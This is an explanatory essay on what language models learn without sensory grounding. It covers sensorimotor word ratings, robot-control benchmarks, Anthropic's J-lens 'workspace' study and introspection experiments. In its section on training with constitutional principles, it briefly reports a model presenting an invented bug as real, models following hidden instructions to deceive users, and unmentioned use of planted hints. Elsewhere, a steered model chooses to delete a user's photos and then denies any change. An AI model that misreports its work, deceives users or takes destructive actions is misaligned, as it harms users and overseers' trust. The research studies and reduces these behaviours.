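An earlier study by Kim and other colleagues suggests that blind people don't learn what things look like just by remembering descriptions. Blind and sighted people disagreed more about the colours of animals than about their size, shape or texture, although colour was the easiest of these for sighted people to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. So people can know a lot about colour without seeing it. This doesn't show that language alone is enough, because blind people have other senses and a body.

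### Rating words by sense and movement

People also write a lot about colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered more of bodily experience in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compares human and model ratings for about 4,442 English words.

The human ratings came from two surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience the thing a word stands for through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense was interoception, the perception of internal states such as hunger. "Flower", for instance, has a rating for smell and another for actions with the torso.

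Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they detected no shortfall.

| Type of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All four |
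|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 dimensions) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6 dimensions) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5 dimensions) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

Sample size probably doesn't explain the decline from top to bottom. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each general dimension but only 105 for each sense. Having fewer pairs makes a shortfall harder to detect, yet they found more shortfalls in the senses. They suggest that the models did worst on movement either because people seldom describe their movements or because such concepts depend more on having a body, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

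GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on the dimensions that people associate with vision. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's training on images, but the two models differ in many other ways. In a later check, DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. Images may have helped GPT-4, but a model can evidently do as well without them.

All four models in the table date from 2023 or early 2024. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found the same weakness in the somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 for hand actions, its best dimension, and −0.08 for vision, its worst. They then trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions, and the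 lowest, for taste, was 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings also improved how the model rated English words, including for movement, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover.

GPT-4o-mini probably already had much of the information about how things smell and feel, and learned from the extra training what the ratings were meant to measure. It is hard to see how 2,400 ratings could have taught it this about more than a thousand other things. The result for vision also suggests that the model already had the information, since GPT-4o-mini accepts images and the older GPT-4 had done well on the same dimension. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less, so what it learned depended heavily on the training format.

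### Having knowledge and recruiting it

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word a model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied which aspects models mention on their own. They took 293 abstract nouns, with English translations, from a German study and asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

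Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. Human coders got nearly the same results on a sample. For each word, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of answers in each category. They then correlated the models' shares with people's within each category and averaged the four correlations. The best model's average was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two separate groups of people.

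Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of people's answers but only 8 to 14% of those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45 to 48% of the models'. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Translation can't explain much of the gap, because a second experiment with 235 other abstract words gave almost the same result (at best 0.37, compared with 0.92 between people).

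Changing the instructions had mixed effects. Asking for more properties helped little. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised the score of the best of the three well-known models to 0.34. Telling them to draw on moments they had personally experienced made all three models' answers less like people's.

The same 21 models did much better when they rated words directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 aspects, including colour, touch, emotion and morality, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with a human level of 0.87. The two tasks used different sets of words, which could explain some of the difference, so Chlapanis and colleagues compared them on 93 words that appeared in both. On average, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating these words but only 32% when listing their properties. The models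 can apparently rate how much a word has to do with emotion, but they don't list emotional properties where people would.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to check whether this information is also present inside two Gemma 3 models. For most aspects, they found a feature whose activation correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, even though the prompt asked only for properties and didn't mention the aspect. Some features tracked the human ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Fixing a social feature at a high value raised the share of social properties in the smaller model's lists by 14.7 percentage points, and doing the same with a sensory feature raised the share of sensory properties by 5.3 points.

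These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best match from many candidates. Some of the features also responded to words unrelated to their aspect. Still, the correlations and the ratings together suggest that the models have much of this knowledge but don't use it unless something in the task calls for it. Similarly, a model can fail to recall a fact directly but find it after some written reasoning.

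One likely reason is that a person who hears "justice" may remember being treated unfairly, while a model has only learned what people write around the word. Post-training seems to widen the gap. Given the same prompt, two base models scored 0.41 and 0.45, and their chat versions scored 0.37 and 0.36. The comparison is imperfect because the base models couldn't do the task without three worked examples, which may have influenced their answers.

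### What people don't bother to write

Text is also a biased sample of what people know, because writers leave out what their readers take for granted. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. In the web text they examined, "murdered" was far more common than "blinked", although people blink thousands of times a day and murder is rare.

For the colour of an object, the effect is roughly

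share of a colour in text ∝ share of that colour in the world × chance that a writer mentions it

Suppose that 95 of every 100 sheep are white and 5 are black, and that writers mention the colour of one white sheep in 1,000 but one black sheep in 20. For every 100 sheep, writers would mention an average of 0.095 white ones and 0.25 black ones, so about 72% of these mentions would be of black sheep. Next-token prediction trains a model to match the frequencies in the text, even when they differ from the frequencies among real sheep.

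Cory Paik and colleagues found this effect in models in 2021. They compared the colours that models predicted for everyday objects with people's judgements and with counts from text. The predictions of models trained only on text were closer to the text counts than to people's judgements. Models also trained on images were less affected.

A good enough model could partly correct for writers' tendency to leave out the obvious. Some texts do state it, such as encyclopedias and books for small children. Expressions like "the black sheep of the family" also make sense only if black sheep are unusual, and a model that has learned that writers prefer to mention unusual things could infer what is usual from what they mention. The model can't correct for omissions that no text states or implies. How hard to squeeze a wet glass while washing it may come close to this, because people rarely write about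 it and would struggle to describe it precisely.

### What people can't put into words

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something isn't a matter of knowing facts. He reasoned that if doing something intelligently required first thinking of the right rule, then thinking of that rule, which can also be done well or badly, would require first thinking of another rule, and so on without end. A person must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first thinking of a rule.

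The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully state. His best-known example is the cyclist, who keeps upright by steering into a curve whenever the bicycle starts to tip. In a simplified form, the required curve is

1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle of the lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner, who couldn't work it out in time.

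Neither argument shows that a model can't acquire skills from text. Ryle argued that a list of facts isn't an ability, but training can also give a model abilities, because it adjusts the weights until the model does something well. Models learned to translate this way. Polanyi's argument implies that text won't state everything a cyclist knows, but models can learn things that text doesn't state, such as the circular order of the months. Even a model that lacks a cyclist's tacit knowledge might be able to write a program that steers by a formula. A cyclist can't calculate fast enough to do this, but a computer can repeat the calculation thousands of times a second.

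Both arguments suggest that a model could describe a physical task perfectly and still be unable to perform it. Researchers can now test this directly by connecting language models to robots.

### Language models in control of robots

Roboticists first used language models only for planning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google's SayCan system of 2022 used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software moved the robot. The following year Google trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations so it could output the movements itself.

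General-purpose models without such training still did badly in July 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several of them guide a simulated robot arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models only had to choose how the hand should move, but none completed more than 5.5% of the tasks. None got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. Many balanced a four-legged robot much better when they could write a control program than when they had to set the forces on its joints one step at a time. This fits the idea that a program can replace some tacit knowledge.

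By November, models had become much better. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and then tried it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine by the end of an episode, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes across all the models.

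The models did well at working out an answer and pressing the right keys, but badly at handling cloth and crockery, which seems to support Polanyi. The difficulty with cloth may not last, though. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes tests with a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with its successor two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

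The remaining failures suggest several gaps, one of which is in precise contact. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a large test of the older Astra on eight real robots and in simulation. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Its success also depended on how it had to express its movements. On one simulated benchmark, it succeeded 18.1% of the time when it gave directions and distances for the robot's hand, and 9.7% when it had to set the angles of the joints. This would be expected if much of its knowledge came from text, since people write "a bit to the left" far more often than they give the angle of an elbow.

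Another gap is in using knowledge when it is needed. In a test covered by 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After a hint to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted it with both hands. In a simulated flat, Astra opened a refrigerator to put milk away, then left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. Such models could almost certainly have explained in text what pot handles are for, or that a refrigerator should be closed. As with the emotions missing from the property lists, they seem to have the knowledge but fail to use it. Other failures in the flat look more like missing knowledge. Astra kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. These are single episodes, so they don't show how common such failures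 are.

Speed is a further problem. According to Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of movement by a simulated robot took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. This worked only because the simulation paused during each call. In the simulated flat, where time kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but the egg had charred by the time it did so. Acting in time is part of skills such as cycling, so a model that needs 40 seconds for each movement doesn't have them, even if every movement is right.

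The successes are also poor evidence of what models can learn from text alone, because all these models have learned from images as well, and perhaps from robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every specialised robot model. For most language models, coding skill predicted skill with robots fairly well, but these two were far better with robots than their coding skill predicted. Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robot use, though its public data can't confirm this.

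### What images, sound and action data add

Images contain details that captions leave out, which is one reason image models and language models agree on broad categories but much less on the finer arrangement. But adding images doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in what a model learned from text. In the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, two Qwen3 models with vision did no better than their text-only versions at listing properties, and did worse at rating words. Marjieh's team found that training on images didn't necessarily make GPT-4 better at judging colours in particular.

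Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, tested whether multimodal models connect a sentence with details it only implies. "Joanne never took milk in her coffee" implies that the coffee is black, and hammering a nail into a wall implies that the nail is horizontal. People respond faster to a picture that fits the implied detail. ImageBind, a model trained on images, sound and other data, gave a sentence and a picture more similar vectors when the picture matched the colour or shape the sentence implied. It showed no such effect for orientation or apparent size, or for the implied loudness of a sound, such as a baby crying in the next crib rather than down the hall. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can learn from pictures and sounds without connecting everything it learns to language.

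Action data come closest to supplying tacit knowledge, because a person can demonstrate a skill without putting it into words. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes robots that learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter from camera images alone, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. The roboticist who had set these tasks as challenges says he expected both to require a sense of force.

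Demonstrations also helped the older Astra, even though its weights stayed fixed. It used recordings of successful attempts to prepare a package of notes, example movements and small programs for later use. Its success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8%. So at least part of the skill could be written down, though only as lists of positions and code that no person would write or be able to follow. The packages were much less useful for tasks unlike those in the recordings.

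Demonstrations also have a reporting bias. People who steer a robot usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so they rarely move the robot's cameras to get a better view, and a model that only imitates them won't learn to do so. Astra had no demonstrations when it used a real two-armed robot to put a flower into a vase. The camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the opening of the vase, so Astra first moved the other arm until that arm's camera did.

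## Which of its internal representations can a model put into words?

A language model may not be able to state everything it represents, even though all it produces is text. For example, when Claude continues a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it breaks its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have some count of the characters. But it might still be unable to say how long the lines are.

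In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model can report. They found that these make up a small part of the model's internal activity, and that the model also relies on them when it reasons silently.

### The Jacobian lens

Their tool was the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which Shone and Dunlap later used to translate neurons' output vectors into words. To see how it works, suppose you slightly change the residual-stream vector h at one layer and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vector at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. For very small changes, doubling the change doubles the effect, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe the effect.

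The Jacobian differs between prompts and positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a position t and a position t′ that was the same or later:

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each layer has its own J. Multiplying an activation by J estimates its effect on the last layer, and the unembedding W turns the result into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

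Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In a question about capitals, strengthening "France" may make "Paris" more likely, but averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, the main effect should be to make the model more likely to say "France".

The older logit lens leaves out J and applies the unembedding directly to h, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last one. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the two on the small model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, and gave words like "been" and "not" in lower layers. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in the next three layers, although "spiders" isn't a likely next word.

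The J-lens also assigns each token a vector at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the steepest steering direction. A small step along it raises the token's score, averaged over contexts, more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

A model has more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of them, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. They chose 25 because adding more vectors typically improved the match no more than adding random ones. Beyond what random vectors could explain, these sums accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The model also seems to hold fewer than 25 separate thoughts at once, since only about six words showed up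 in the J-lens at a time when Claude read a list of unrelated words.

### What the J-space is used for

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the vectors for soccer and rugby, Claude named rugby. This result is unsurprising because the lens picks out vectors that make the model say particular words. The researchers then split a fuller representation of each concept into a J-space part, with only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

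Claude could also bring concepts into the J-space on request. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange". When it had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Its control was imperfect, because telling it to ignore a concept made that concept more active than not mentioning it.

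The results on reasoning are less circular than those on report, because the swapped word never appears in the answer. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but swapping "spider" for "ant" in its internal representations changed this to "6". On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the effect didn't come only from some of "eight" being contained in the vector for "spider".

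The same swap can change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space.

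Other tasks used the same information without depending on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
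| Say whether the language changes partway, after a French sentence was inserted | Yes | Yes |

Similarly, in the line-length example, Claude could report the count, but the count entered the J-space only when a question required it. While Claude was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". The same swap then changed its answer to "65".

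Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries, sonnets and answers to open trivia questions became worse than those of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the trivia result suggests that this is truer of recognising an answer than of producing one. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read them back.

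### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say in a situation should also change what it does there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They let it work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each one and added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They had the model answer with principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, in the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers without them. They trained it only on these answers, not on the work before the interruption.

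Nobody interrupted the model during testing. In one test, the model took the place of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and it was then asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, for instance by exaggerating legal risks. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

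The J-lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" after the training. Removing the vectors for such words brought the trained model's first score back up to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so those vectors accounted for nearly all of that improvement. In the second test, the trained model's score rose to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, to 0.48. The gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have come from something else.

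### How much of a workspace is it?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how the brain makes information conscious. In this theory, most processing happens in specialised systems, and people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all these systems can use. The comparison concerns access consciousness, which means that information is available for report, reasoning and control, whether or not anyone feels anything.

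They acknowledge several limits. The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its lists, such as "spider, legs, eight", don't show how the concepts are related, and some make no sense. The first third of the layers seems nearly empty, which could be a fact about the model or a failure of the approximation. The brain's workspace also relies on loops of activity, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once per token and can loop only by writing tokens and reading them back.

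Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, call the work a landmark but point out that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and no activity of its own between inputs. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues see strong evidence for a set of representations with special access to report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected stream, because the J-lens selects vectors with large effects on later output, and these vectors might influence much of the network for unrelated reasons.

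The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he objects that the study drops most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally go along with being reportable. He also notes that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree, which is a reason to doubt that their tool is novel, but not that the structure exists. His first objection is harder to answer, though reportability alone wouldn't explain why swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the choice of author but leaves the continuation in Spanish.

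Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated part of the work with two junior researchers on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The tests on multilingual prompts succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. In two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these results don't show that the model used that concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and the model too weak, and he still finds the main claim convincing. He thinks the reflection training adds little support, since other theories could also have led someone to try it.

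Qwen's vocabulary also shows how much the J-lens depends on which concepts have their own token. The vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the J-lens output when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model more likely to miss a pun.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run further experiments on open models and write most of the report. The models' layers again fell into an early, a middle and a late block. Small changes in the early layers affected the output for longest. If the middle block were special because it retains information, changes there should have had the longest-lasting effect.

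### How accurately do models report their own states?

A model can describe its own state correctly without using that state, for example by inferring it from text it has just written. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires that an introspective report be accurate and that the state cause it by an internal route. It also requires that the model represent the state as its own, which is harder to test.

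The evidence that models have access to their own internal representations is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Models also used hints about an answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

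A more direct test is to add a concept to the model's activations and ask the model what it notices. When Gurnee and colleagues added a J-lens vector, Claude named the concept in most trials, but it rarely did so when they added the part of a concept outside the J-space. In a forum post, Viswanath reports the same difference, and adds that the part outside the J-space still influenced the model's behaviour although the model denied its presence.

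Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared models' reports with what a probe can read. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, added a large vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%, though the model scored only 37.7% when they added the vector a few layers later. The probe did better than chance even when the model's weights were random, which suggests that the vector leaves a strong trace that is easy to find. A model that can report it may still be unable to report anything subtler.

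Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a state that also affects what models do. Other researchers had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this direction to three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. As a control, the models also answered after seeing only the text they had written with the direction added. They almost never named pain more often than in this control, and the largest model didn't name it once in 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question hardly helped.

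A probe could still tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy at the point where the models gave their reports. The pain direction also changed the models' choices. When Ferrara added it to the largest model, the model chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% for the sadness direction.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the direction. It made the models write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of their 160 test completions contained a word for physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" from the list may therefore have been partly right. But the largest model, without extra training, always said wrongly that nothing had changed.

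Ferrara also trained the two smaller models to report the state, using examples with identical text but different activations. After training, the models named the state correctly on every new task, so they could in principle report it. The training carried over poorly to other states. An earlier study by Ferrara, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), suggests that apparent introspection may sometimes be only noticing that something is unusual.

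### Knowledge that doesn't reach words

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence about what it represents. Sometimes a better question is enough to get the model to report the information, as with the length of a line. In other cases, as with Ferrara's models, the information can affect a model's choices, but the model reports it only after special training. This differs from failing to recall a fact, because the model may be using the information while it denies having it.

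Much of what lies outside the J-space concerns grammar and bookkeeping. Some of it belongs to concepts that the model can name, such as "soccer", or to concepts that the J-lens misses because they have no single token. Variance also doesn't measure knowledge, so the share of variance outside the J-space doesn't show that models are unable to report 90% of what they know.

Models may have particular trouble reporting how they reach an answer. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier Anthropic research on how a Claude model added two numbers. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, which its training text would have explained many times.

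## Does representing an experience amount to knowing what it is like?

Claude's account of how it adds numbers probably came from descriptions people had written, as does most of what a language model can write about pain, colour or fear. Whether such a model could know what these experiences are like for people is a separate question from whether it has felt experience of its own, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from access consciousness. The answers don't have to match. A dog presumably feels a great deal without knowing what it is like to read a novel, and on some philosophical views, a system that felt nothing could still have part of what it takes to know what fear is like.

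### The bat and the black-and-white room

Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. Researchers can study the physical facts about this ability without having it themselves. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even someone who knew all these facts wouldn't know what perceiving by echo is like, because one can grasp that only from the bat's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* explains that he concluded only that nobody yet understands how minds could be physical, not that they are non-physical.

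Frank Jackson went further in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything about the physics and biology of colour vision from a black-and-white screen. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about colour vision that she didn't know.
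3. So some facts about colour vision aren't physical.

Most people share the intuition behind the second step. In a 2022 survey, 82% said Mary wouldn't know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. The vision scientist Knut Nordby came close to her situation, since he studied colour but saw only in black and white.

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) applies the Mary story to models trained only on text. Mary knows every physical fact, while such a model has only what people happened to write. She also has human eyes and a human brain, and already knows what it is like to see grey. If even she doesn't know what red looks like, a text-only model almost certainly doesn't either.

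*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that arguments like this one lead to dualism, the view that the mind is non-physical, and calls that defeatist for an applied field. But many physicalist philosophers reject Jackson's conclusion that there are non-physical facts and still accept that Mary lacked some *knowledge*. The comparison with language models depends only on her lacking that knowledge.

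### What Mary gains

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He argued that if she really knew everything physical about colour vision, she could work out in advance what colours look like. In his example, someone tries to trick her with a blue banana as her first coloured object, and she notices that it is the wrong colour. His critics doubt that this proves his point, because Mary might first learn what blue looks like from the banana itself, and then use her scientific knowledge to work out that the colour must be blue. If Dennett is right, a complete enough description could convey an experience, but that wouldn't help today's models much, because nobody has written such a description.

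David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities but learns no new facts. For Lewis, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember it, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. On this view, the question about language models is partly practical, because one could look for each ability separately. A model with a camera can pick out red objects, but Lewis meant recognising the experience of seeing red, not the object. It is also unclear what inside a model would count as imagining red.

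Earl Conee tried to show that someone can have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. His example is Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades that lie between two others. Once someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she can imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it looks like. The reverse also seems possible, since a person who can't visualise anything still knows what green is like while staring at a lawn. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that Mary needs to know what red is like in order to gain the abilities, so the knowledge can't consist of those abilities. If these objections succeed, passing every test of ability would not settle whether a model knows what an experience is like.

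Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance, which he considered a third kind of knowledge besides facts and abilities. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, and for a quality of experience that means having the experience. So a model that felt nothing could know every fact about pain without being acquainted with it. If a model felt something, it would be acquainted only with its own feelings, which might be nothing like a toothache.

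The most popular reply among physicalists is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam while believing that he himself is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge but arguably learns no new fact about where anyone is. In the same way, Mary may already know every fact about seeing red and lack only a concept of it that people form by having the experience. Brian Loar described this as a concept that the experience triggers. On this view, a text-trained model could represent all the facts and still be unable to think of them in the way that someone who has seen red does.

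Derek Ball and Michael Tye deny that such concepts require experience. They rely on the same externalist view of meaning as the elm and beech example. They argue that if people can have the concept of an elm by deferring to experts, Mary can share other people's concept of red by talking to them. Torin Alter replies that Mary can borrow the concept this way but masters it only when she sees red. If a language model belongs to the linguistic community, it might likewise have a concept of red without having mastered it.

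Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still think, for instance about whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. But he accepts that sensory representation can be part of a concept such as "red", though this is much less plausible for "two".

Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the Mary thought experiment separates seeing colours for the first time from learning which colour is which. Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing whose usual colour she knows from her studies. She now knows what the colours look like, but if someone shows her four coloured slides, she can't tell which one matches the sky. A text-only model is in the opposite position. It links the sky with "blue" and places "blue" closer to "purple" than to "orange", but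 it has had no visual input.

### Colour as a pattern of similarities

The structural view holds that an experience, such as seeing red, is defined by how similar it is to every other experience. If this is right, a model that learned all the similarities would have learned what there is to know about how red looks. Fleming and Shea (2024) discuss a milder version, in which these similarities make up only part of what an experience is like.

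GPT models' judgements of colour similarity correlate with people's, but a correlation compares the model's "red" with people's "red" from the start. The structural view makes a stronger prediction, which is that one could remove the labels and work out from the similarities alone which colour is which. Kawakita and colleagues, in *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, tested this by comparing groups of people. They collected judgements of how different 93 colours look from one another, then searched for the matching Γ between two groups' colours that gives the lowest value of

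Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is how different colours i and j look to one group, D′_kl is how different colours k and l look to the other, and Γ_ik is how strongly the method matches colour i with colour k. If it matches i with k and j with l, the total stays low only when i and j look about as different to the first group as k and l look to the second. As Kawakita and colleagues stress, the calculation uses only the distances within each group and no information about which colours correspond.

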